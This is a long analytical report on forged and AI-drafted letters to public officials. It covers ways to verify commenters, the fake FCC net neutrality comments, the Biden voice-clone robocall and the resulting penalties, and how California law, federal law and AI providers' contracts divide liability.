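Watermarking would work only if the provider marked its API output and let public offices check for the mark. The mark is harder to detect in short letters, and editing weakens it. A vendor that runs an open-weight model may produce text with no watermark. Even a clear result would prove only where the words came from, since a letter that a resident drafted with the same model to make her own points would carry the same mark.

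### Asking the person named

An office has to check the person rather than the text to establish whether someone agreed to a letter. The least demanding check is a CAPTCHA, a test that people pass more easily than software. Weiss recommended one, and the Brennan Center reports that Regulations.gov has since used Google's version. A CAPTCHA makes automated submission harder, but a person who passes can still enter someone else's name, and the test doesn't apply to comments sent by email or through the portal's bulk API. The Brennan Center adds that it collects data about users and can obstruct people with visual impairments.

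A bill published by the House Oversight Committee (2024) would have required agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment, and to label mass comments. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) welcomed the bill because it built on ACUS's recommendations. But verifying that the submitter is human would not catch a vendor's employee who submits a hundred comments under other people's names.

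Email or phone confirmation is a stronger check. The office sends a code to the address on the comment and accepts the comment only when somebody enters the code. This proves that the sender controls the address, so it would stop a forger who used a resident's real email address without her knowledge. A forger could still supply his own address, although Weiss points out that the addresses would leave a trail for investigators.

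People are more likely to confirm a comment while submitting it, so asking then is fairer to genuine commenters than asking later. The Southern California agency contacted 172 people after their emails had arrived, and only five replied. If it had discarded every comment without a reply, it would have lost 97 percent of that sample, including an unknown number of genuine comments. Requiring confirmation at submission would still end fully anonymous comments unless the office accepted them separately and labelled them as unverified.

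An identity check against an official document or a voter record would offer the strongest protection against letter 4. It would also exclude some people who lack documents and frighten others who have reason to stay out of a public record, such as a tenant criticising her landlord. In Planning Magazine, the planner Kelly Hickler warns that fear of data leaks can put people off, and prefers a light check such as a ZIP code. A ZIP code is easy to give but proves very little, because any list of addresses includes it. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley, suggests that an office could validate people before letting them comment anonymously. This would hide their identities from the public, but a leak at the office could still expose them.

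None of these checks distinguishes letter 2 from letter 3, because a supporter can confirm her email address, prove her identity and truthfully say she agrees with the letter without knowing who paid for the campaign.

Sampling comes closest to answering both questions, and it bothers far fewer people. The office picks names at random and asks each person whether they sent the letter, what they saw before they agreed, and who contacted them. If 5 percent of the names in a campaign were false, 60 answers would give the office a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If 200 people answered and 20 denied writing, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the whole campaign who would deny it would be about 7 to 15 percent.

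These figures assume that the people who answer are typical of the rest, so an office should follow up a small sample by phone or post instead of emailing a large one once. Some people will have forgotten a letter they approved. But if many respondents describe the same text message or advertisement, the office has a lead on the organiser and can ask who funded it.

Offices can also make simpler mistakes, such as miscounting comments. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that figure to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a docket with 310 comments, which showed more than a million the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal when the real number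 was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question from the form, a change that placed no burden on genuine commenters.

To gauge public opinion, an office can also rely less on its mail. Kreps and Kriner recommend district polls and town meetings, and the Brennan Center suggests surveys of people who have used a government service. These methods cost money and capture less detail than a good letter, but a vendor can't easily flood them.

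### Reporting a false letter to the provider

The office and the provider each have information the other lacks. The office can learn that a person never agreed to a letter, and the provider may be able to find the account that generated it. Anthropic has acted on an outside tip about a radio station in the Central African Republic, and a report from a county board could likewise start an inquiry.

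A useful report to a provider would include the text of several disputed letters, the dates they arrived, any sign of which vendor delivered them and a statement that the people named deny writing them. The provider could search its logs for matching drafts and then ask the vendor for its consent records. A match would show which account produced the text, but not whether the vendor, the client or a recruiter added the name.

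Such reports can put genuine commenters at risk, because their letters may describe an illness or a dispute with an employer. An office should share only the letters it needs to, with names and addresses removed. It may also have to contact several providers, because it usually won't know which provider's model the vendor uses.

It would need to move quickly, because a provider that keeps logs for 30 days can search for a letter drafted on the first of the month only until about the end of that month, unless it has already flagged the account. Under a zero-retention contract or a cloud arrangement that keeps the traffic from the provider, the provider may have nothing to search. The best remaining evidence would then be the vendor's own records.

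## Who paid for fake net neutrality comments and the Biden robocall

A vendor's own records can be false too. In 2017 Fluent, a New York marketing company, supplied millions of comments for a broadband industry campaign. When people complained that their names had been used, Fluent allegedly lied to its client and fabricated the web pages that had supposedly asked for their consent, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. Fluent later agreed to pay $3.7 million to settle with New York's attorney general.

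Investigators traced both that campaign and a 2024 robocall imitating President Biden from the people who commissioned them to the firms that did the work. As far as is publicly known, the authorities have secured money only from intermediary companies in both cases. The broadband companies that funded the comments owed nothing, and the consultant who planned the robocall refuses to pay.

### How the industry campaign got its names

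Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal the rules it had adopted under President Obama, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that 18 million of them were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

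Fake comments came from both sides of the debate. The industry's campaign for repeal spent $4.2 million and produced about 8.5 million of them, at about 49 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that on the other side, a 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments under fake names, and investigators could not find the source of another 1.6 million. The student needed almost no money to submit nearly as many fake comments as the industry.

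The client was Broadband for America, a group whose backers included AT&T, Comcast and Charter. It wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, according to the attorney general's findings quoted by Fierce Network. The group's lobbying firm hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. MediaPost reports that people had given their names and addresses to enter online sweepstakes or get gift cards. In principle, the forms would also include a request to support repeal, which people could accept or ignore.

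Six lead generators skipped that step or faked it. One advertising company that claimed to have recruited about 1.5 million supporters had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records that thieves had stolen and dumped online in 2016, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Most of the rest came from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. Other lead generators passed the work to subcontractors, and at least one subcontractor ran no sign-up sites.

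Five years before ChatGPT, one company also used a text-generation program to produce more than a million comments, which it attached to names it had gathered fraudulently. The fraud consisted of taking the names, which required only a list of them.

Free Press' *New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021), a statement by a group that campaigned for net neutrality, says the broadband industry's FCC campaign also produced 500,000 fabricated letters to Congress. Three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns and committed fraud in nearly all of them. According to the attorney general's findings, which SecureWorld quotes, those campaigns produced more than a million fake comments for other agencies and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials. The lead-generation business was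 therefore regularly producing fake letters to legislators well before any vendor added AI.

### What the lead generators paid

New York reached its first three settlements in May 2021 and three more in May 2023.

| Firm | Fake comments in the docket | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $550,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $150,000 |
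| LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient | More than 2.3 million together | $615,000 together |

The last total comes from Insurance Journal (2023), and the comment count beside it is a minimum. The Independent reports more than 840,000 comments for Ifficient and 1.5 million each for LCX and Lead ID, but the 1.5 million may be the combined figure for LCX and Lead ID.

The six firms agreed to pay about $5 million in all, or about 59 cents for each of the industry's 8.5 million fake comments, and some of them had also faked millions of messages for other clients. The settlements came years after the FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. A lead generator that expected to settle on those terms four or six years later might still have taken the job.

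### Why the funders paid nothing

Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General* that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not violated New York law. The companies did have warnings, however. According to Common Dreams (2021), the campaign's organisers wrote in their emails from May 2017 about press reports of unauthorised comments, but carried on with the campaign.

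The companies had a real defence. Paying for advocacy is lawful, they had hired specialists through a lobbying firm, and at least one of those specialists lied when complaints came in. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove that the companies knew the comments were fake, because the emails showed only that the organisers had seen news coverage.

But the organisers could easily have found out. The fabrication was so extensive that phoning a few dozen of the supposed supporters would very probably have exposed it. If a client is liable only for what it directly knows, it has a reason not to make those calls. The landlords' association in the late-fee campaign would be in the same position if it heard complaints about stolen names and asked its vendor only for reassurance.

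The attorney general's office also described the industry's effort as a secret campaign that passed off paid submissions as unpaid public support. The settlements dealt with the use of people's identities without consent, which is the offence in test letter 4, and nobody paid a penalty for the secrecy. If every supporter had been real and willing, the companies would apparently have paid no penalty for hidden sponsorship of the kind in letter 3.

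### A $150 recording and 9,581 calls

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. He had also worked for Dean Phillips, the challenger whom Dean.Bot imitated until two days before the calls. Kramer said that Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls.

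The investigators had emails and payment records for nearly every step, which the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) sets out:

- On Saturday morning Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The man made two versions with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs and sent them back 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid him $150.
- Kramer sent the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that makes automated calls, along with a list of likely Democratic voters and the number to display as the caller ID.
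- On Sunday evening Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls, using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle a number of them.

The number on voters' caller ID reached Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign. Kramer had found the number in a public filing and chose it deliberately. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a sentence telling people to call it if they wanted no more calls, so Sullivan spent her evening answering confused voters.

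### Three cases against Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It started from $1,000 for each illegal call, doubled that because the conduct was deliberate and harmful, and applied it to the 3,000 calls its staff had verified:

$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost Kramer about $19.2 million. His offence was transmitting false caller ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC said the offence does not depend on what the caller says, though it treated the imitation of Biden's voice as evidence of intent and a reason for a heavier fine. If Kramer had played the same recording from his own number, this law would not have applied.

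Kramer has refused to pay, and for now he may not have to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which would consider the facts afresh. No interest builds up in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so its deadline for suing Kramer is the end of September 2029. The department sued another robocaller, Scott Rhodes, eight months after the FCC fined him, and won the full $9.9 million. No such suit against Kramer is publicly known.

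New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate, based on calls to 13 residents. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that 11 of each remained by the time of the trial. Kramer admitted organising the calls and testified that he had meant them as a warning about AI. The jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025.

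Juries do not explain their verdicts, but the defence made legal arguments as well as presenting Kramer's account of his motives. It called the primary a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned, and argued that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. A prosecutor who relies on a narrow election law may therefore have to argue about who counts as a candidate, even when the defendant admits what he did. An election law would also not help a resident who found her name on a letter about gas heaters.

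The third case was a civil suit by the League of Women Voters, a voting rights organisation, and three voters. All three voters had realised the call was fake and voted anyway, but the court still treated them as victims of an unlawful attempt to stop them from voting. Kramer never responded, so the judge took the complaint's factual allegations as true and entered a default judgment in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains the damages. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under two New Hampshire laws on political calls. The court tripled the total to $7,500 each because Kramer had acted knowingly.

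The acquittal did not prevent this, because a civil claim needs only a preponderance of the evidence and these claims relied on different statutes. Although other people had dialled the numbers, the court held Kramer liable for the firms that acted on his instructions. It also banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the United States. Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500 either, and told Insurance Journal (2025) that he never responded to the suit because "I was already acquitted on 22 counts".

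### The carrier, the calling firms and the makers of the voice

Lingo is the only party known to have agreed to pay a government penalty, although it neither wrote nor recorded the message and nobody has shown that it knew what the calls contained. American carriers must attach a digital rating to each call showing how much they trust the caller ID. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, saying Lingo had given these calls the top rating without checking whether the caller had any right to use Sullivan's number. Fortune (2024) reported that Lingo said it had complied with all the rules and had no part in producing the calls. It settled for $1 million in August 2024.

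Lingo must now also confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and may give the top rating only to calls from numbers that it assigned itself, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The voters and the League dropped their claims against Lingo in March 2025, without costs or fees to either side, according to the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025).

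Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation settled the same suit through a consent judgment, which the court approved on 29 May 2025, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters’ Robocall Lawsuit* (2025). Kramer said the calling company did not know what he was doing. That is hard to accept entirely, because somebody at Voice Broadcasting added a sentence to the end of the recording, and anyone who played it would have heard what sounded like the president asking Democrats not to vote.

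The magician was not a defendant in any of these cases. He knew he was imitating the president, but Kramer said the magician had not known how the recording would be used, and their messages are consistent with that. When Kramer sent him a news article about the calls with the word "shhhhhhh", he reacted with disbelief. He later told NBC News about his part and gave evidence to the FCC and in the civil suit.

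ElevenLabs, the provider in this case, reportedly suspended the account that had made the recording. It was not a defendant either, and the FCC's order mentions it only as the source of the software. Pindrop, a voice security firm, had analysed the audio and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' system, which gave ElevenLabs something to act on within days. Emailed letters seldom contain evidence of which provider's system wrote them.

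### A duty to check mattered more than knowledge

| Party | Knowledge of the deception | Duty at issue | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband companies | Warnings, no proven direct knowledge | Not to commit fraud knowingly | No penalty |
| Lead generators | Fabricated the consent | Not to use people's names without consent | About $5 million in settlements |
| Kramer | Planned the calls | Telephone and election laws | Acquitted; refuses to pay $6 million fine and $22,500 damages |
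| Calling firms | Disputed | Telephone and election laws | Consent judgment |
| Lingo | None shown | To verify caller ID | $1 million settlement |
| ElevenLabs | None shown | None that the FCC enforced | No known penalty |

The broadband companies had more warning than Lingo, but they avoided liability because New York had to show that they knew of the fraud. The FCC only had to show that Lingo had failed to check a phone number. ElevenLabs was at least as directly involved in the deception as Lingo, since its software made the voice, but the telephone rules imposed no similar duty on it.

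Lingo was also much easier to pressure than Kramer. Sixteen days after the calls, the FCC warned that other carriers could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with illegal calls within 48 hours. A carrier cannot operate without connecting to other carriers, whereas a consultant can ignore letters from federal regulators for years. A model provider has some of the same power over an advocacy vendor that relies on its API, although the vendor can switch models far more easily than Lingo could have switched telephone networks.

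### What applies to letters

New York's cases against the lead generators are the closer precedent for an AI letter vendor. They were based on the use of people's identities without consent, so it didn't matter whether a person, a template or a program had written the comments. A vendor that takes names from a purchased list runs the same risk today, and a better language model doesn't reduce it. Its client could probably use the broadband companies' defence, at least until someone showed that the client knew people hadn't consented.

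Fluent's fabricated web pages also show that a vendor that invents supporters can fake the records of their consent. A provider or prosecutor who asks for proof of consent should compare the records with what some of the named people remember.

Much of the response to the robocall depended on telephone law. Carriers have to help trace illegal calls, and by 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life Corporation had identified Kramer as the client in response to a subpoena. New York, by contrast, took about four years to reach its first settlements over the fake net neutrality comments. New Hampshire also requires a prerecorded political message to identify who is paying for it, so hiding a call's sponsor was itself unlawful.

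Telephone law also sets liability per call, with a federal minimum of $500. If that minimum applied to letters, a vendor that sent ten in strangers' names would owe at least $5,000, and one that sent 20,000 would owe at least $10 million. At the rate implied by New York's settlements, 59 cents per letter, the second vendor would owe $11,800.

A provider could still write part of Lingo's settlement into its contracts. The settlement's customer identity check would not have stopped the robocall, because Voice Broadcasting knew who Kramer was. Nobody checked whether he had the right to use Sullivan's number. For letters, the equivalent is the right to use the signatory's name, so a provider would do better to require vendors to confirm each supporter's agreement, with a code sent to her own email address or phone, before a letter goes out.

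## How law and contracts divide liability today

California passed two laws in 2026 against fake messages to officials, but neither requires a provider or vendor to confirm that a supporter agreed to a letter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1736 on 13 July and SB 1159 on 30 September. Neither has an urgency clause, so both should take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1736 applies only to lobbyists, lobbying firms and their employers. SB 1159 applies to everyone, but only when they use AI, and it has no penalty of its own.

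### AB 1736 covers clients that employ lobbyists

California's Political Reform Act of 1974 already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support. AB 1736 extends the ban to lobbyist employers, meaning anyone who employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm. According to the text on the legislative tracker GovBuddy (*AB 1736*, 2026), these employers may not create a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" of a proposed law or administrative action, or cause a message to be sent to a state official in the name of an invented person or a real person who has not consented.

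This ban would cover the landlords' association if it had a lobbyist in Sacramento, as trade groups fighting a bill usually do. It would not cover a group without a lobbyist, however much the group spent on letters. The enacted clause uses the term "lobbying employer", but the Act defines "lobbyist employer". This is probably a harmless mistake, since the official digest uses the right term, but a defence lawyer may raise it.

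The rule on names closely fits test letter 4. The rule on fictitious appearances applies less clearly to letter 3, where willing supporters sign and the sponsor stays hidden. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the Act and sponsored the bill, calls the banned practice "astroturfing", according to the Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments' *AB 1736 (Pellerin)* (2026). A prosecutor could argue that making four thousand recruits look like a spontaneous protest creates a fictitious appearance. The association would reply that its supporters are real people who oppose the bill, and that the law does not require a letter to name its sponsor.

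AB 1736 also protects only state officials and candidates. The Act defines an agency official as one who works for a state agency. An air district is a regional body, so the law probably would not have covered the emails to the Southern California board.

The new clause does not mention the offender's state of mind. Under the Act's general provisions, a knowing or wilful violation is a misdemeanour, which the attorney general or a district attorney can prosecute. The commission can also impose administrative fines, long capped at $5,000 per violation, generally without having to prove intent. This could matter a great deal to a client that asks its vendor no questions. The broadband companies escaped liability in New York because nobody could show that they knew of the fraud. In California, the commission could instead consider whether a client caused the false messages, though the client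 would argue that its vendor did.

A software vendor is usually not a lobbyist, a lobbying firm or a lobbyist employer, so the ban doesn't bind it directly. But another section of the Act covers people who aid a violation or negligently cause one, if someone pays them to plan, organise or direct a regulated activity. That section might cover a vendor that recruits the supporters and runs the campaign. A vendor that only rents out software has a better defence, so CiviClick's claim that it is merely "a conduit" has some legal importance. A provider that sells access to a model doesn't plan or direct any of the activity.

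AB 1736 passed both houses without a vote against it (LegiScan, *CA AB1736*, 2026). Its author, Gail Pellerin, presented it as a response to AI and wrongly told colleagues that bots had sent all 22 million net neutrality comments. But the ban she extended applies whether or not AI is used, so it also covers a forged form letter.

### SB 1159 covers everyone but has no penalty

SB 1159 forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person contacted or appeared before a governmental agency. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) has no exception for vendors or providers and is not limited to state agencies. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who worried about losing the "friction" in public engagement, wrote the bill. His original version only declared that AI systems are not persons. A committee proposed the ban on false representation in June.

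SB 1159 contains no penalty and names no enforcer. The legislature's lawyers marked AB 1736 as creating costs for local government because it expanded a crime, but they did not mark SB 1159 that way. This suggests that the legislature did not mean SB 1159 to create a new offence.

Prosecutors might still enforce SB 1159 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". San Francisco's city attorney used that law in 2024 to sue 16 websites that made fake nude images, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026). The complaint treated breaches of other statutes as unlawful business practices, and a prosecutor could try the same with SB 1159. The law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 20,000 forged letters could in theory cost a vendor $50 million,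 though a judge would decide the actual amount.

The prosecutor would first have to prove that someone used AI. If CiviClick used none in Southern California, as it has stated, that would be a complete defence under SB 1159. A vendor might also argue that AI wrote only the body of the letter and that ordinary software added the false name. A court might well reject this argument because the false claim comes from the letter as a whole, but SB 1159's wording does not rule it out.

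The "knowingly" requirement protects a client whose vendor lied to it. It also protects the provider in almost any realistic case, because a provider seldom learns whose names a vendor puts on the drafts. Supplying a model also probably does not count as using it to deceive an agency.

Letters 2 and 3 fall outside the ban because a natural person sent each of them, and the law has no rule about who paid. A letter is harder to classify when the supporter once ticked a box to authorise letters on every future housing bill, since she may not know that this one exists.

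The rest of SB 1159 excludes AI systems from the definition of "person" in California's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and the coast. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The resident in letter 1 meets this test, but a Californian version of the British service that sends one resident's objection to every housing project might not.

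The new definition may change little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) notes that no agency currently treats AI as a person. The law lets agencies check for AI with tools that a separate statute requires large developers to provide, but the committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, which leaves out typed letters.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They said officials would have to decide, without clear criteria, which comments came from humans, and could do so accurately only by questioning the commenters. California's open meetings law for local bodies allows people to comment under an alias. The coalition also feared that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and ignore her comments. Supporters, including associations of cities and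 counties, worried more about staff time and real residents' comments being overlooked.

### Older laws on impersonation and false statements

California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online, knowingly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An email in the name of Anthony Clewis, the San Pablo resident, would meet most of this definition if he never agreed to it. The purpose is harder to prove, because the sender presumably wanted to influence the air district rather than harm Clewis. A prosecutor could argue that the sender meant to defraud the board, but fraud usually involves money or property.

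Two other California laws are a poor fit for letters to regulators. One prohibits using a person's name without consent to advertise or sell something, and such a letter does neither. The other bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote in an election, and an air board's vote on water heaters is not an election.

SB 1111, another bill from 2026, extends the laws on impersonation and on the commercial use of a person's identity to "digital replicas", which are realistic imitations of someone's voice or appearance. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announces a new law matching that description. The change would help against a cloned voice like the one in the Biden robocall, but not against a typed signature, because that isn't a digital replica.

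For comments to federal agencies, the main criminal law is 18 U.S.C. § 1001, which punishes knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. Prosecutors could find it hard to prove that a false name is material. If a comment matters only for its content, as Herz argues, a defendant can say that the name could not have influenced the agency. Prosecutors can answer that a comment beginning "As a physician" carries weight partly because of who seems to have written it.

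The same statute covers much less of what people send to Congress, where it applies only to administrative matters and authorised investigations and reviews. It normally wouldn't cover a forged letter urging a representative to vote no. It also doesn't cover a letter to a state legislator about a state bill.

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since April 2024 prohibits falsely posing, in or affecting commerce, as a government body or a business, and allows the agency to seek civil penalties. The rule's definition of a business includes nonprofit organisations, so it might cover a letter in the name of a charity that never approved it, if the FTC could show a sufficient connection to commerce. The rule does not cover letters in the name of private residents.

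In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also sought comment on making companies liable if they provide goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, someone will use for impersonation, which could affect model providers directly. The extension was still a proposal in mid-2025. Even if the FTC adopts it, the rule would be hard to apply to a political letter because it requires a connection to commerce.

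### Hidden sponsors and the gap in lobbying disclosure

Federal law mostly does not regulate letter 3. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and report if they contact federal officials on a client's behalf. A firm that only persuades members of the public to write does not have to register. In 2007, the Senate considered requiring disclosure of paid grassroots lobbying but removed the provision from the bill.

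The Constitution probably doesn't prevent Congress from trying again. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier disclosure law after reading it narrowly. The Court accepted that Congress could require disclosure of pressure put on its members through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign".

California requires more disclosure than the federal government. A person who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or regulation has to file a report, and that total includes spending to get other people to write to state officials. The landlords' association might have to report its campaign even if it employed no lobbyist. But it would file the report after spending the money, and the official who opens the letters doesn't see it.

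### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and courts have applied it to campaigns with a hidden sponsor. In the 1950s, a group of railroads paid a public relations firm to turn the public and state governments against the trucking industry. The firm presented its material as the spontaneous views of independent citizens and civic groups. When the truckers sued under antitrust law, the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The Court disapproved of the deception but held that antitrust law did not govern attempts to influence legislation.

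*Noerr* doesn't give astroturfing general immunity, because the Court was interpreting only the Sherman Act. But it shows why a legislature that wants to stop hidden sponsorship is on safer legal ground requiring disclosure than banning the campaign.

The law also strongly protects anonymous political speech. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100, and the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A resident who fears her landlord can rely on the same principle to write to the council anonymously.

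Signing someone else's name is different from writing anonymously. Readers can see that an anonymous author has withheld her name, and can discount the message accordingly. A forged signature falsely attributes an opinion to another person, who may reject it and who has a free speech interest of her own in not being misrepresented.

The Supreme Court has also refused to exempt petitions from ordinary law. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), it allowed a libel suit over letters to President Reagan about a candidate for public office. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the leading opinion distinguished that law from those against lying to officials or impersonating them. A narrow ban on using real people's names without consent should therefore survive a challenge. A court would be much more likely to strike down a ban on all AI-written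 comments, since it would also stop the resident in letter 1.

### Whether Section 230 protects the provider

A provider sued over a letter might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a person libelled in a social media post can usually sue the author but not the platform.

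The law doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information. A language model composes its reply word by word, which looks like creation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that the protection would not cover AI-generated text, but courts have not settled the question. Providers can argue that a model is a tool, like a spelling checker, and that the user who writes the prompt supplies the substance.

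The answer may depend on which part of the letter is unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal. The false name makes letter 4 illegal, and the vendor adds it. The model's harmless paragraph about late fees does not contribute to the illegality, so the provider would have a good defence under this test even if it counted as the paragraph's author.

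The defense would be weaker if the model invented the harmful fact. If a tool like Influent's, which made up a memory for Rachel Antell, invented an accusation against a named landlord, the landlord could argue that the accusation came only from the model. He would still have to prove libel under the ordinary rules.

In most cases about letters, the provider may not need Section 230, because the plaintiff would first have to show that the provider broke some law. Selling a general service to a wrongdoer is seldom enough to show that. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by running services that the group behind it also used.

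### What the contracts make the vendor responsible for

The contracts put nearly all the responsibility on the vendor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the vendor, as the customer, responsible for all activity under its account, so it can lose access because of what one client did. Anthropic may suspend the vendor if it reasonably believes there has been a violation, and does not have to compensate the vendor for lost business.

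The terms also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. Anthropic could use this clause against forged letters by asking an advocacy vendor for its consent records, without waiting for a new law. No published case shows it doing so.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and losses. Anthropic and its customers give each other different ones:

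- Anthropic defends the customer if a third party claims that authorised use of the service infringed its intellectual property.
- The customer defends Anthropic against third-party claims about the data it submitted, or about uses that broke the usage policy.

Suppose a resident sued Anthropic over a letter written in her name and won $10,000. The vendor would have to reimburse Anthropic if it had put her name in the prompt or broken the rule on impersonation. If she sued the vendor instead, it could not recover its costs from Anthropic, because impersonation is not an intellectual property claim of the kind Anthropic covers.

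Anthropic's terms cap most liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year, which may be very little because text is cheap to generate. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so a small vendor could owe far more than it ever paid for the model and might go bankrupt. The indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of the law.

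OpenAI has divided responsibility in much the same way. Under an earlier version of its *Business Terms*, a vendor was responsible for everyone who used its application. The vendor also indemnified OpenAI against claims over policy violations, its inputs and the application itself. This indemnity was broader than Anthropic's because it covered claims about the application even if the vendor had followed every policy. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, lists a new agreement in force from 1 January 2026, so a vendor should check the current wording before relying on these details.

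OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, promise API customers protection against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. They contain no similar promise about impersonation. OpenAI also tells users of its personal agents, called dots, that they are responsible for what the agents do and share. A resident who lets an agent write to her council would therefore be responsible to OpenAI for what the agent sends.

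How much of this liability the vendor passes on to the client depends on their contract, and the contracts behind the disputed campaigns are not public. Business software firms commonly require a customer to promise that it has the right to use any data it uploads, and to cover the cost if that is false. Such a promise is reasonable if a union uploads its own membership list, but it makes little sense if the vendor recruits supporters from its own database, as CiviClick described doing in Southern California, because the client cannot check the names. A vendor can also refuse risky clients, as Delphi did when it barred political organisations after OpenAI suspended it.

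The client has usually promised the provider nothing. Anthropic could not sue the landlords' association for breaking the usage policy if the association dealt only with a consultant and a vendor. The vendor could sue the association under their own contract, but it has little reason to if it wants more business from trade groups.

### Why the person named cannot enforce the usage policy

A provider's ban on impersonation probably gives no rights to a resident who finds her name on a forged letter. The ban is a promise that the vendor makes to the provider, and she is not a party to their contract. Under Anthropic's terms, the agreement benefits the parties and their successors.

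California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court set three conditions. The outsider must stand to benefit from the contract, giving her that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and letting her sue must fit their aims and reasonable expectations. The court used this test to reject a worker's claim against the payroll company her employer had hired.

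The resident would meet the first condition, since a ban on impersonation protects her. She would struggle to meet the other two, because a vendor signs up to get a language model and neither the vendor nor Anthropic expects lawsuits from strangers. Even if she succeeded, she would be enforcing the vendor's promise not to impersonate people. Anthropic doesn't promise anyone that it will catch violations.

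She has better claims against whoever used her name. California's online impersonation law lets people sue if they suffered damage or loss. The state's courts also recognise a claim against anyone who uses another person's identity without consent for their own advantage, "commercially or otherwise". She would have to show some injury for either claim, and many people in her position have lost only a few hours. The Unfair Competition Law would not help her much, since private individuals can sue under it only if they lost money or property.

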